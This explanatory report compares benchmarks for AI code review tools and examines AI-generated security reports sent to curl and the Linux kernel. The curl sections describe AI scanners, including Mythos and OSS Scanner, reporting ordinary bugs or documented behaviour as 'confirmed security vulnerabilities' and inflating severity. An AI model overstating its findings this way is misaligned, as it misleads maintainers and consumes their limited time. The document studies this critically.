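*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) penalizes a code review tool for any comment that doesn't match a change human reviewers requested. The benchmark contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. In 500 of them, reviewers had asked for changes, an average of 1.9 per pull request. The other 500 were clean, meaning that reviewers had asked for no changes and a search of later fixes had found no missed bugs. An LLM extracted the requested changes from the review discussions, and graduate students checked them. To score a tool, another LLM splits its review into separate points and decides which of them match a requested change. Every other point counts as a false positive, as does any comment on a clean pull request.

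A true but trivial comment usually counts as a false positive and lowers a tool's score. It earns credit only if a human reviewer made the same request. This can happen because the benchmark excludes pull requests that contain only formatting or documentation requests, but may keep such requests when they appear alongside others. A true and important comment that the human reviewers never made also counts as a false positive. This treats code as fine if reviewers didn't comment on it, although they often miss things. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their search for later fixes can miss hidden bugs too.

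The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are. The best single-pass F1 score was 21%, from GPT-5 running in a tool called PR-Review. It found 36% of the requested changes, with a precision of 15%. The models tested are from 2025, so current ones may do better.

PR-Review, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 1,101 false positives. To find out what was wrong with them, Zeng and colleagues read a random sample of 100 that concerned how the code functions.

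| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood the surrounding code | 48% |
| Treated a large change as a risk in itself | 17% |
| Too vague to act on | 16% |
| Didn't know the project's or field's conventions | 13% |
| Objected to a deliberate departure from usual practice | 3% |
| Other | 3% |

About a third of these comments were vague or overcautious. Some, for example, told the developer to "verify" new logic without naming a flaw. Such advice isn't exactly false, but it gives the developer nothing to fix. No category covers real bugs that the human reviewers had overlooked, either because such bugs were rare or because the researchers were looking for causes of error and didn't separate them. The sample also left out comments on style and documentation, so it can't show how many false positives were true but trivial.

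Zeng and colleagues improved the results by running a tool several times on the same change and having a model merge the reviews. Different runs found different problems. Merging ten reviews from Gemini 2.5 Flash raised recall from 13.9% to 30.4% and F1 from 15.3% to 21.9%. Those figures imply that precision stayed at about 17%, so the merged review found about twice as many of the requested changes but must also have contained about twice as many unwanted comments.

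### c-CRAB's executable tests

Matching comments by meaning requires a judge, and matching them by wording often fails. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, which avoids both by turning human reviewers' comments into small programs that test the code. For example, one reviewer noticed that a function would crash on a malformed keyboard layout, so the test passes only if the function rejects that layout without crashing.

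An AI tool reviews the original pull request, and a separate coding agent then revises the code by following the tool's comments. If the revised code passes the test, the tool gets credit. OpenAI's Codex described the keyboard problem in very different words from the human reviewer, and its comment scored zero on a standard measure of shared phrases, even though it led to a fix that passed the test.

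The team began with 1,313 human comments and kept 234, from 184 pull requests. They dropped comments that were conversational or too vague to test, comments they couldn't produce a working test for, and comments the coding agent couldn't carry out even when given the human's own words. They didn't filter by importance, so a request about code organization can count as much as one about a crash.

| Tool | Comments | Tests passed |
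|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% |

The score ignores comments that don't help pass a test, whether they are trivial, false or about a serious bug that the human reviewers missed. It therefore doesn't reflect the time it takes to read Claude Code's thousand extra comments. Those comments also helped less than the ranking suggests. Only 42 of the tests run the code, and Claude Code and Codex each passed 16 of them. Claude Code's whole lead came from the other 192 tests, which search the source code for an expected change.

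Some of these source checks can be passed with only one solution. In one case, a reviewer asked for a database field with no fixed length limit because somebody might enter too much text. Claude Code noticed the same problem but failed the check because it suggested raising the limit instead. That seems fair if the higher limit would also eventually be too small, but it means the check measures whether the tool agreed with the reviewer's fix as well as whether it noticed the problem.

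Zhang, Ruan and colleagues also read 92 of the tools' comments by hand and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. They conclude that the concerns the tools raise are mostly different from people's, but not worse. However, they counted a comment as useful if it pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement, so a correct remark about a variable name could qualify. Most of the comments were therefore sound, but this result doesn't establish that developers would gain by reading them. The sample also covered only six pull requests.

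### AACR-Bench's longer list

A benchmark can also treat unlisted comments more fairly by making its list longer. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 comments from human reviews of 200 pull requests and added 1,114 proposed by six language models, for a total of 1,505. At least two software engineers checked each comment, and a core team settled disagreements. A tool can therefore earn credit for a true comment that no human reviewer made, but only if one of the six models had also proposed it.

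The engineers checked whether each comment was correct, what type of issue it raised and how much context it required. They didn't rate its importance. Of the 1,505 comments, 626 (42%) are about maintainability or readability. One points out an empty function that should have a purpose or an explanation. Another warns of a missing check that could crash the program. Each counts as one match, so this benchmark directly rewards minor comments on the list.

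A correct comment that isn't on the list still counts as a false positive, and there are probably many such comments. Of the 1,145 listed comments that at least one model found, 1,027 (90%) were each found by only one of the six models. A seventh model would presumably make more correct comments that aren't on the list, and these would lower its precision.

The benchmark's F1 score also barely reflects how much a developer has to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.1% as an agent that could explore the code, and 14.5% when it saw only the changed lines and the pull request's description. The published rates imply that it wrote about 380 comments in the first case and 7,400 in the second, or roughly 2 and 37 per pull request. The agent found 10% of the listed issues, while the other version found 43%. Few developers would consider these two reviewers nearly equal, but their F1 scores are close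 because the second version's higher recall almost makes up for its lower precision.

Newer tools still differ widely in how much they comment. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports results against a reference set of the same size, 1,505 comments. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 23% to 29% but a precision of only 7% to 8%. With the later Opus 4.8, recall was 13% and precision 16%. Codex was the most selective, with 5% recall and 28% precision.

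### The ten comments under five scoring rules

LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, uses another rule in its internal benchmark, described in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026). The company removed nitpicks and questions from its reviewers' comments, which left 64 substantive issues. A tool's coverage is the share of these issues it finds. Its precision is the share of its comments that a judge considers correct, whether or not they are on the list. This rule doesn't penalize a tool for finding a real bug that the reviewers missed, but it also counts correct nitpicks toward precision, even though the company removed nitpicks from its own list.

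The table applies each rule to the running example, with and without the eight style remarks, on the assumption that human reviewers flagged only the double charge and the deleted records. For AACR-Bench, it shows the results both if the longer list includes the style remarks and if it doesn't.

| Benchmark and score | True but trivial comment | Real bug missing from the list | Ten comments | Without style remarks |
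|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench, signal-to-noise ratio (judge's instructions) | Rewarded | Rewarded equally | 9 | 1 |
| SWR-Bench, F1 | Usually penalized | Penalized | 17% | 50% |
| c-CRAB, tests passed | Usually ignored | Ignored | 50% | 50% |
| AACR-Bench, F1 (remarks listed) | Rewarded | Penalized | 90% | 17% |
| AACR-Bench, F1 (remarks not listed) | Penalized | Penalized | 17% | 50% |
| ReviewBench, F1 | Rewarded | Rewarded through precision only | 64% | 50% |

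Deleting the style remarks raises the score under some rules, lowers it under others and leaves the c-CRAB score unchanged. SWR-Bench's result is the most sensible here, but only because it would score a newly discovered security hole the same way as a spelling remark. Its separate score for comments about how the code behaves would exclude the style remarks. That is a reasonable compromise, though not every comment about behavior is important.

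These rules don't account for the importance of an unlisted comment, so they can't consistently reward one that reports a serious bug and penalize one that reports a typo. To do that, an evaluator would need severity labels that experts can agree on.

### Measures that would capture triage

Severity-weighted recall gives a tool more credit for finding serious problems. It is the total weight of the problems found divided by the total weight of all the problems on the list. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of research papers, gives a major concern a weight of 3, a moderate one 2 and a minor one 1.

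Suppose the list for the running example contains both serious bugs and all eight style points. The AI reviewer found nine of the ten, so its ordinary recall is 90%. With the weights from the paper-review study, its recall is (3 + 8) ÷ (3 + 3 + 8) = 79%. That is still high for a reviewer that missed half of the serious bugs, because three spelling mistakes count as much as one bug that deletes customer records. The earlier example used invented values of 300 minutes for a serious bug and one minute for a style remark. With those weights, recall falls to 308 ÷ 608 = 51%. Weighting therefore works only if the weights reflect how much the harms differ, and a scale from 1 to 3 seems much too narrow for software.

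Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, apply severity weights to code review. In their own set of 150 samples, a critical finding counts as 4, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ordinary F1, by 0.365 to 0.343, but Sonnet won on the weighted version, by 0.543 to 0.485. Some of the paper's figures conflict. It reports that recall fell when Haiku's findings were combined with another model's, which should be impossible. The size of the gap is therefore unreliable, but the reversal shows that the choice between models can depend on whether serious findings count for more.

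CR-Bench tags bugs by severity and breaks down recall by tag. In the November version, GPT-5.2 with rereading found 45.8% of high-severity bugs and 27.0% of medium-severity ones. But the overall detection rate gives every bug the same weight. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark of 350 pull requests, gives more weight to those that drew more human comments. One with 25 comments counts about 2.4 times as much as one with three. This favors changes that people discussed at length, which don't necessarily contain the most dangerous bugs.

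Severity-weighted recall never falls when a tool adds more comments, so it needs to be paired with a measure that reflects the order or length of the comment list. Precision among the top *k* comments is the share of the first *k* that are of the kind sought. With a fixed comment budget, the benchmark either counts only the problems found in the first *k* comments or limits the tool to *k* comments. Ranking scores give a useful comment less credit the further down it appears. The simplest is reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first useful comment. Another is nDCG, which is the α-nDCG measure described earlier without the discount for repeats.

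The table shows scores for the ten comments in two orders. In the first, the eight style remarks come first, the comment about the double charge is ninth and the false warning is last. In the second, the comment about the double charge moves to the top. Only comments about serious bugs count as useful.

| Measure | Double charge ninth | Double charge first |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all ten comments | 10% | 10% |
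| Recall, all ten comments | 50% | 50% |
| Precision, top three comments | 0% | 33% |
| Recall with a budget of three | 0% | 50% |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11 | 1.00 |
| nDCG | 1 ÷ log₂(10) = 0.30 | 1.00 |

Ordinary precision and recall are the same for both reviews, although a developer who stops after three comments would catch the double charge in only one of them. The two ranking scores are a perfect 1.00 even though the reviewer missed the deleted records, because they measure only how well the tool ordered the comments it made. Recall within a budget is the most useful single number here because it falls when the tool either misses a bug or buries it. Somebody has to choose the budget, though. Three comments may be enough for a small fix but far too few for a large change with five serious bugs.

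Researchers already use ranking measures for related tasks. *Which Link Should I Look At First?* (2026) uses nDCG, reciprocal rank and precision for the top item to test how well software orders the links in a code review. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) uses precision among the top *k* to score lists of possible problems in code that a project's tests don't reach. Across 13 projects, the number of relevant items in the top five was about 19% higher when a language model ranked the list than when fixed rules did.

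According to *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), researchers commonly compute a "top-*k*" score by having a model write *k* candidate review comments and keeping the score of the best one. This rewards a model for making more attempts and doesn't account for the developer who would have to read them all.

None of the five benchmarks in the comparison scores the order of a tool's comments or limits their number. Such a test might expose weaknesses. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) found that language models could list a broad range of plausible problems in code written in Go, but that their priorities didn't reliably match those of human reviewers. It advises developers to use the models' list of problems but distrust how they rank them.

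Two of the benchmarks could test triage with little extra work. In the March version of CR-Bench, each tool had to label its comments as high, medium or low severity, but the judge saw only the file, the line and the text of the comment. Researchers could use the same data to check whether a tool's "high" comments are more likely to be bug hits than its "low" ones. In c-CRAB, they could ask each tool to rank its comments by importance and give the coding agent only the first three. A tool that wrote seven comments per pull request would then lose credit if style remarks pushed the problem a human reviewer had caught out of the top three.

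## Real bugs reported as security vulnerabilities

A miscategorized finding rests on a real fact but has the wrong label. In security reporting, it is either an ordinary bug reported as a vulnerability or a real vulnerability reported as more harmful than it is, which is called severity inflation.

The label matters because a vulnerability creates far more work than an ordinary bug, which mostly just needs a fix. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet. For each vulnerability, he and the other maintainers write a fix, work out which release introduced the flaw, write a public advisory, assign a CVE (an identifier in a public list of known vulnerabilities) and discuss it all with the reporter. Organizations that use curl then have to respond. A useful report of a real bug can therefore still waste time if it labels the bug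 a vulnerability.

### Threat models

Whether a defect is a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model, which states what the software protects and what an attacker might already be able to do. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, a page of the kernel's documentation, lists what the kernel guarantees, such as that users without special privileges can't change its configuration or crash the machine. A bug that lets them do either is a vulnerability. If only the administrator can cause the same crash, it is an ordinary bug, since the administrator could already shut the machine down.

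| Defect | Ordinary bug if | Vulnerability if |
|---|---|---|
| A command crashes the kernel | Only the administrator can run it | Any user can run it |
| A corrupted disk crashes the kernel | The driver only has to handle well-formed disks | The driver's documentation says it withstands hostile ones |
| A function crashes on malformed text | Other code always checks the text first | A stranger's text can reach it unchecked |

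The first two rows follow the kernel's rules, and the third applies to most software. In each row, the faulty code could be identical in both cases, so a model given only the faulty function can't determine which label is right.

Two groups can also reasonably disagree about whether a defect is a vulnerability. The kernel's developers don't count crashes from corrupted disks as vulnerabilities because attaching a disk requires special privileges, and they hold the administrator responsible for what is on it. A public library that lets visitors plug USB sticks into its computers might count the same crash as a vulnerability, because strangers could use it to disable the computers. The kernel page acknowledges that Linux distributions, which package the kernel with other software, have their own threat models.

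A useful test is to compare what attackers can do with the bug to what they could do without it. If the attack only works for somebody who already has full control of the machine, the bug gives that person nothing new. The kernel page also applies this test to chains of bugs, classifying a bug as a "weakness" rather than a vulnerability if it breaks one guarantee only after the attacker has broken another. The page also excludes attacks that take far more effort than the result is worth, such as building a working keyboard emulator to recover seven bytes of leftover memory.

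### Common forms of inflation

Some reports assume that an attacker has already broken in. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a post by a software maintainer, gives several examples from the maintainer's inbox. One report warned that if a web application's public folder contained a link to the server's list of user accounts, visitors could download the list. That is true, but somebody would have to put the link there first, and anyone able to do that could probably publish the list in some other way.

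Another of the post's examples is less clear-cut. A web server signed its cookies with a secret key and read them with a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. The report said that if the key leaked, an attacker could take over the server. The post treats the leak as one more invented condition, but the choice of tool does make a leak worse, because a leaked key would normally only let an attacker forge cookies, which is much less serious than running code. The post accepts that maintainers should fix a real bug if it greatly increases the damage from another common one, though it says such bugs usually don't require a CVE or private handling.

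Other reports include a reproducer that calls an internal function directly, which proves that a defect exists but not that an attacker can reach it. In one, a function failed on malformed text, and the report said that attackers could use this to make a service unavailable. The reproducer skipped the checks that normally surround the function, and the report never showed how an attacker could get past them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open source projects such as Kubernetes, describes a variation in which a model writes code similar to the application and then attacks that code. The CNCF regards this as a hint that the application itself isn't vulnerable.

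Little CMS is an open source library for managing color. To find out whether reporters were reading its code, the maintainer added a comment that said "This can potentially be an overflow" above some lines that looked unsafe but were safe, because other code had already checked the data. According to Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), several reports of a "high importance vulnerability" arrived within days, with no steps to reproduce it. These reports were false, but they show how a model that looks at only a few lines can mistake harmless code for dangerous code.

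Reports also frequently misjudge privileges. For example, CNCF says that if software already requires root access (full control of the machine), a user's ability to take privileged actions with it isn't a vulnerability. CNCF adds that maintainers may need hours or even days to evaluate each low-quality report.

Reporters also exaggerate how far an attacker can reach. A security researcher who writes at sidechannels-pub.pages.dev admitted doing this with a real flaw in a desktop application. The researcher called the flaw "remote code execution", meaning that an attacker elsewhere could run programs on the victim's machine, although the attack required local access. The researcher also called it "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything, although the application had to be in a particular state. The researcher later sent a toned-down version, but the company's bug program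 closed the report as having "no security impact". The exaggeration may have been the reason, as the researcher believes, but the program might also have rejected an accurate report of a flaw that required local access.

An attack can also require conditions that are possible but extremely unlikely. curl has hundreds of options, and Stenberg complains that AI models try bizarre combinations of them until something unexpected happens. Some are combinations that no real application would ever use, and others fail every time, so a programmer who used one would notice immediately. He says issuing CVEs for these problems protects no users and creates work for everyone.

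### From fabricated reports to real bugs at curl

In 2025, many of the AI-written reports sent to curl described flaws that didn't exist. The project stopped paying bounties for vulnerabilities at the start of February 2026 and also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and curl returned to HackerOne on March 1 without the bounties.

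By late April, the fabricated reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that nearly all now involved AI. The maintainers confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a rate at or above that of 2024, before the surge in AI reports. A much larger share than before described real bugs that did not affect security.

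It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from ending the bounties, because the AI tools were improving too. Stenberg dates the first accurate AI-assisted vulnerability report to August 2025, when a Google team called Big Sleep found a flaw that later received a CVE. The next month, Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of over 200 possible problems, most of them found with an AI code analyzer called ZeroPath. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from the list. The rest included some false positives and many minor points that they disagreed with or didn't think worth changing. Curl was also receiving fabricated findings during this period.

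After an informal poll on social media, Stenberg listed more than two dozen projects that reported the same trend, including Firefox, Python, git and Wireshark. The maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him, according to etn.se's *New problem*. People who hadn't seen the trend may have been less likely to reply to the poll. The maintainer of Little CMS was still complaining about invented flaws in June, which suggests that the change didn't reach every project at once.

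Large companies still received weak reports too. In May, GitHub security engineer Jarom Brown said many submissions didn't show any real effect on security, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Some described theoretical attacks that didn't stand up to scrutiny, and others covered problems GitHub had already listed as ineligible.

### Five claimed vulnerabilities, then 45

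In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic said that its new model Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organizations would get access at first. Somebody with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl's security team spent several hours on the five and agreed that only one was a vulnerability, which they rated low severity. Another was "just a bug", and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

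Stenberg calls those three false positives. By the definitions used here, they are closer to miscategorized findings, because they describe the software's behavior correctly but treat documented behavior as a flaw.

The report also described about twenty bugs that Mythos did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. Mythos was thus much more reliable at finding bugs than at identifying which ones threatened security, although five cases are too few to measure the size of the difference.

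Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others in the industry attributed the result to curl's strong security instead. They have a good point, since earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, which left fewer flaws to find. Stenberg also conceded that Mythos might do much better on other software.

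Anthropic's OSS Scanner looks for vulnerabilities in important open source projects. The curl project enrolled in late October and received an automated email on November 5 reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg later published the maintainers' verdicts. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as just bugs. Three more weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong, with a recommended change that would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

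| Findings reported as vulnerabilities | Number | Confirmed | Just bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |
| Ordinary reports to curl, 2026 | Not given | 15–16% | About 43% | Roughly 40% |

The last row combines a confirmation rate from April with an average for "just bugs" from later in the year, so it is approximate.

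OSS Scanner's results are close to those in the invented example of ten review comments. About 91% of its 45 findings described real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. In the example, factual precision was 90% and precision for serious bugs was 10%. A fact-checker that removed every finding without a real defect would have deleted four findings and left the maintainers with 41 reported vulnerabilities, 36 of them mislabeled.

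OSS Scanner's findings were much more likely than ordinary reports to describe a real problem, but somewhat less likely to be vulnerabilities. The second difference may not mean much, because curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities and now dismisses more of the far-fetched ones. If the maintainers had confirmed two more findings, the confirmation rate would have been 7 in 45, or 16%, the same as in April. But the stricter standard can't explain most of the gap in the share of "just bugs".

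OSS Scanner's main mistake was to classify ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. It didn't greatly exaggerate the harm, rating 44 of the findings as low severity and one as medium. The maintainers lowered the medium rating to low. Stenberg says that AI is still bad at distinguishing bugs from vulnerabilities, but that human reporters are bad at it too.

### What the reports cost curl, and what they found

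By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his time on them and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The quality of the reports didn't reduce the work, because maintainers can often dismiss a fabricated report once they find the invented part, but they have to understand a real defect before they can decide how much it matters.

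The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for July. Stenberg said that within days they felt relieved and returned to reviewing new features, improving the documentation and working on parts of the code they had neglected. This is unusually direct evidence of the work that the reports had displaced, but it doesn't show how much of that work the useless reports displaced, since the maintainers stopped accepting useful ones too. Stenberg didn't yet know whether the pause had helped any attackers.

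On September 15, soon after reports resumed, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. When curl uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could interrupt the transfer and make curl keep using memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run code on the user's machine. The bug clearly passes the test of comparing what an attacker can do with and without it, because an attacker with no prior access would gain control.

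The maintainers still rated the flaw "high" rather than "critical". The user has to upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server, and the attacker has to know what kind of machine curl is running on and predict how it arranges its memory. An attempt would most likely just crash the program. The maintainers nevertheless brought the next release forward by two weeks. The flaw was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

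OSS Scanner, which sent curl 36 mislabeled bugs, also found curl's most serious flaw in almost three years. A maintainer who had blocked the service because of its poor labels would have missed that flaw. According to Stenberg, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. In April he had expected the year's total to be closer to 50. He objects when people tell him to ignore the "slop", because most of the reports are accurate and ignoring real flaws would leave curl's users exposed.

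### The Linux kernel's flood of correct reports

Reports to the Linux kernel's security list changed in a similar way. Kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote in a comment on the news site LWN, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. The number rose to about ten a week over the following year because of AI slop, then to five to ten a day from the beginning of 2026. Most of the 2026 reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

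According to the Linux kernel documentation, most of the bugs people report through the security team are regular bugs they have wrongly classed as security bugs. A report can be correct about the defect and wrong about whether it threatens security. The documentation doesn't give a percentage, and its statement covers reports by people as well as by AI.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, another leading kernel maintainer, is more positive. At a conference in March 2026 he said that AI-assisted reports to open source projects were now "good, and they're real", according to the security researcher at sidechannels-pub.pages.dev. *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026) reports that he had also tried a deliberately simple prompt on the kernel, which produced 60 possible problems with proposed fixes. About two-thirds of the fixes were right. That is impressive for so little effort,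 but the figure doesn't measure how many of the bugs threatened anyone's security.

Kroah-Hartman said that the kernel could handle the increase because it had a large team. Smaller projects may not be able to. If a volunteer maintains a library alone, ten correct reports a day could take up all their available time, even if each one led to a small improvement.

### Why many people report the same bug

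Every day, Tarreau also wrote, two people using slightly different tools would find the same bug, which he said had never happened before. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds said that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). Maintainers were spending their time forwarding messages or explaining that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

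People who give the same code to similar models will often get some of the same answers, whereas people who read the kernel by hand are likely to choose different files and notice different things. Suppose that 20 people each scan a project once, and each scan has a 50% chance of finding a particular easy bug and a 1% chance of finding a particular hard one. If the scans are independent, the maintainers can expect ten reports of the easy bug, nine of them redundant. There is only an 18% chance that anyone will report the hard bug, and less than a 2% chance that two people will. More scans therefore mainly produce more copies of the easy findings.

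Secrecy makes this worse. People usually report vulnerabilities in private so that attackers don't learn about them before there is a fix. But reporters can't see one another's messages on a private list, so even a careful person may not be able to find out that someone else has already reported the bug. Calling an ordinary bug a vulnerability sends it to this private list, which can lead to duplicate reports.

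Publishing a flaw can also attract reports. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, an "army" of researchers with AI tools starts looking for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Some of this checking is useful. But the maintainer of Little CMS describes fixing a minor flaw, which someone else then copied from the fix and turned into a CVE. The flaw let a malicious color profile make the library read a few bytes past the data it should have read, which could stop some programs with an error. The maintainer kept receiving further reports about the fixed flaw, each more alarming than the last.

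### Is a duplicate a warning?

In May, someone using the sales address of a firm called ROI AI posted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a thread on the public mailing list oss-security. They argued that duplicates, if they occurred, would be a good signal for deciding what to fix first. They also doubted that duplicates were common, since none of the dozen or so flaws they had reported to one project had yet been called a duplicate. That is weak evidence from a single reporter with a commercial interest, and it conflicts with what the kernel's maintainers have seen.

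Jacob Bachmeyer (2026), who replied in the same thread, rejected most of the post but thought this argument might be partly right. If two well-meaning people have used a common tool to find the same flaw, an attacker could do so too. The maintainers should then perhaps stop keeping the flaw secret and fix it faster, because secrecy slows the work and no longer offers much protection.

The invented example of 20 scans supports this reasoning. Two people would almost certainly report the easy bug, but two would very rarely report the hard one, so a second report is strong evidence that a bug is easy to find. It doesn't show that the bug is dangerous. A crash that requires administrator privileges remains an ordinary bug however many people find it. A duplicate also doesn't help the maintainers judge urgency if they have already released a fix, as they had in many of the cases that frustrated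 Torvalds. A second report of an unfixed vulnerability might change their plans, but a seventh probably won't.

Torvalds and Bachmeyer agree on more than their tone suggests. Torvalds also argued that bugs found with AI are practically never secret and that handling them on a private list wastes everybody's time.

### How useful is "just a bug"?

A mislabeled report may still lead to a worthwhile fix. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, argued this in a comment on Stenberg's April post. Some of the bugs AI had found in HAProxy were more than ten years old. They were harmless at the time, but a new feature could have made them exploitable. The developers expected early fixes to spare them rushed releases and arguments over whether a bug was a vulnerability. The commenter called the period exhausting but thought clearing the backlog was a great thing.

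Fixing a bug is less useful if nobody is likely to encounter it. Stenberg says ordinary users report problems that have happened to them, while AI mostly finds theoretical ones. When he wrote about the 45 findings, eleven were still waiting for a fix, and he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. If each finding took two hours to assess, the low end of CNCF's estimate for low-quality reports, the maintainers would have spent 90 hours to confirm five low-severity vulnerabilities, or 18 hours for each. That time would be justified only if the other 36 fixes were also worth something.

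The maintainers' labels may also be wrong. Overloaded maintainers have a reason to call a borderline vulnerability a bug, just as reporters have a reason to do the opposite. Stenberg has said he intends to reject more reports of problems that don't harm any real users. But curl's maintainers can't see how every application uses their library, so a combination of options that seems absurd to them might be in use somewhere. The CVE program allows appeals, and another organization can assign a CVE if curl wrongly refuses to. Since late October, curl has handled its less serious vulnerability reports in public, so anyone can read all 45 findings and argue for a different label.

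## Measuring severity judgment

To test how well a model rates severity, an evaluator needs a scale and a set of trusted ratings to compare with the model's. Many projects rate severity as low, medium, high or critical. Companies and public databases often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means no severity, 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical.

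### Scoring one small bug

The scorer picks a value for each of eight inputs, and a fixed formula turns them into the score.

| Input | What it describes | Values, from least to most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Physical, local, adjacent network, network |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs conditions the attacker can't control | High, low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | High, low, none |
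| User interaction | Whether a victim has to do something | Required, none |
| Scope | Whether the attack affects resources beyond the faulty component's authority | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How much the attacker can read, alter or disable (three separate inputs) | None, low, high |

Each value stands for a number. In version 3.1, if the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

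Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is.

The Little CMS flaw described earlier is a good example. A malicious color profile makes the library read a few extra bytes and can stop a program with an error. A cautious scorer might choose a local attack, low complexity, no privileges, a user who has to open the file, and a low effect on availability. The impact is then 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83, and the score is 3.3, or low. The table shows how the score changes as a reporter adds one claim after another.

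| Added claim | Input that changes | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.3 | Low |
| The file can arrive over the internet | Attack vector: local to network | 4.3 | Medium |
| The crash takes down a whole service | Availability: low to high | 6.5 | Medium |
| Nobody has to open the file | User interaction: required to none | 7.5 | High |
| The extra bytes might contain passwords | Confidentiality: none to high | 9.1 | Critical |
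| The attacker might be able to alter data | Integrity: none to high | 9.8 | Critical |

Some of these claims could be true in certain settings. For example, a website that automatically converts uploaded pictures might read the profile without anyone opening it. But the reporter would have to show that such a site exists and that the bug affects it. The maintainer of Little CMS says the flaw was impossible to exploit and had no effect beyond the errors.

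### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Suppose a tool rates 100 findings, of which 5 are critical and 95 are low severity. A tool that labels everything low is right 95% of the time but misses every critical finding. A tool that marks 20 findings critical, including the right 5, is only 85% accurate but misses none. An evaluator can compare them more sensibly by assigning a penalty to each kind of error, such as 100 for a missed critical finding and 2 for a needless escalation.

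| | Everything low | 20 marked critical | Everything critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% | 5% |
| Missed critical findings | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Needless escalations | 0 | 15 | 95 |
| Total cost | 500 | 30 | 190 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

The ranking of the first two tools is not very sensitive to how the errors are weighted. The tool that labels everything low would rank higher only if a needless escalation carried more than a third of the weight of a missed critical finding.

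These costs also favor inflated severity ratings. To minimize expected cost, a tool should mark a finding critical whenever the chance that it is critical exceeds 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%. Even the tool that calls everything critical has a lower cost than the one that calls everything low, though its ratings give the maintainer no information. The fixed cost of 2 is probably wrong at that extreme, because a maintainer who has seen 95 false alarms may not take the five real ones seriously. Reporters and maintainers would also choose different costs, because reporters don't have to handle the escalations.

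Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that doesn't require costs in money or hours. It counts how far apart two ratings are, so calling a low finding critical is a worse error than calling it medium:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

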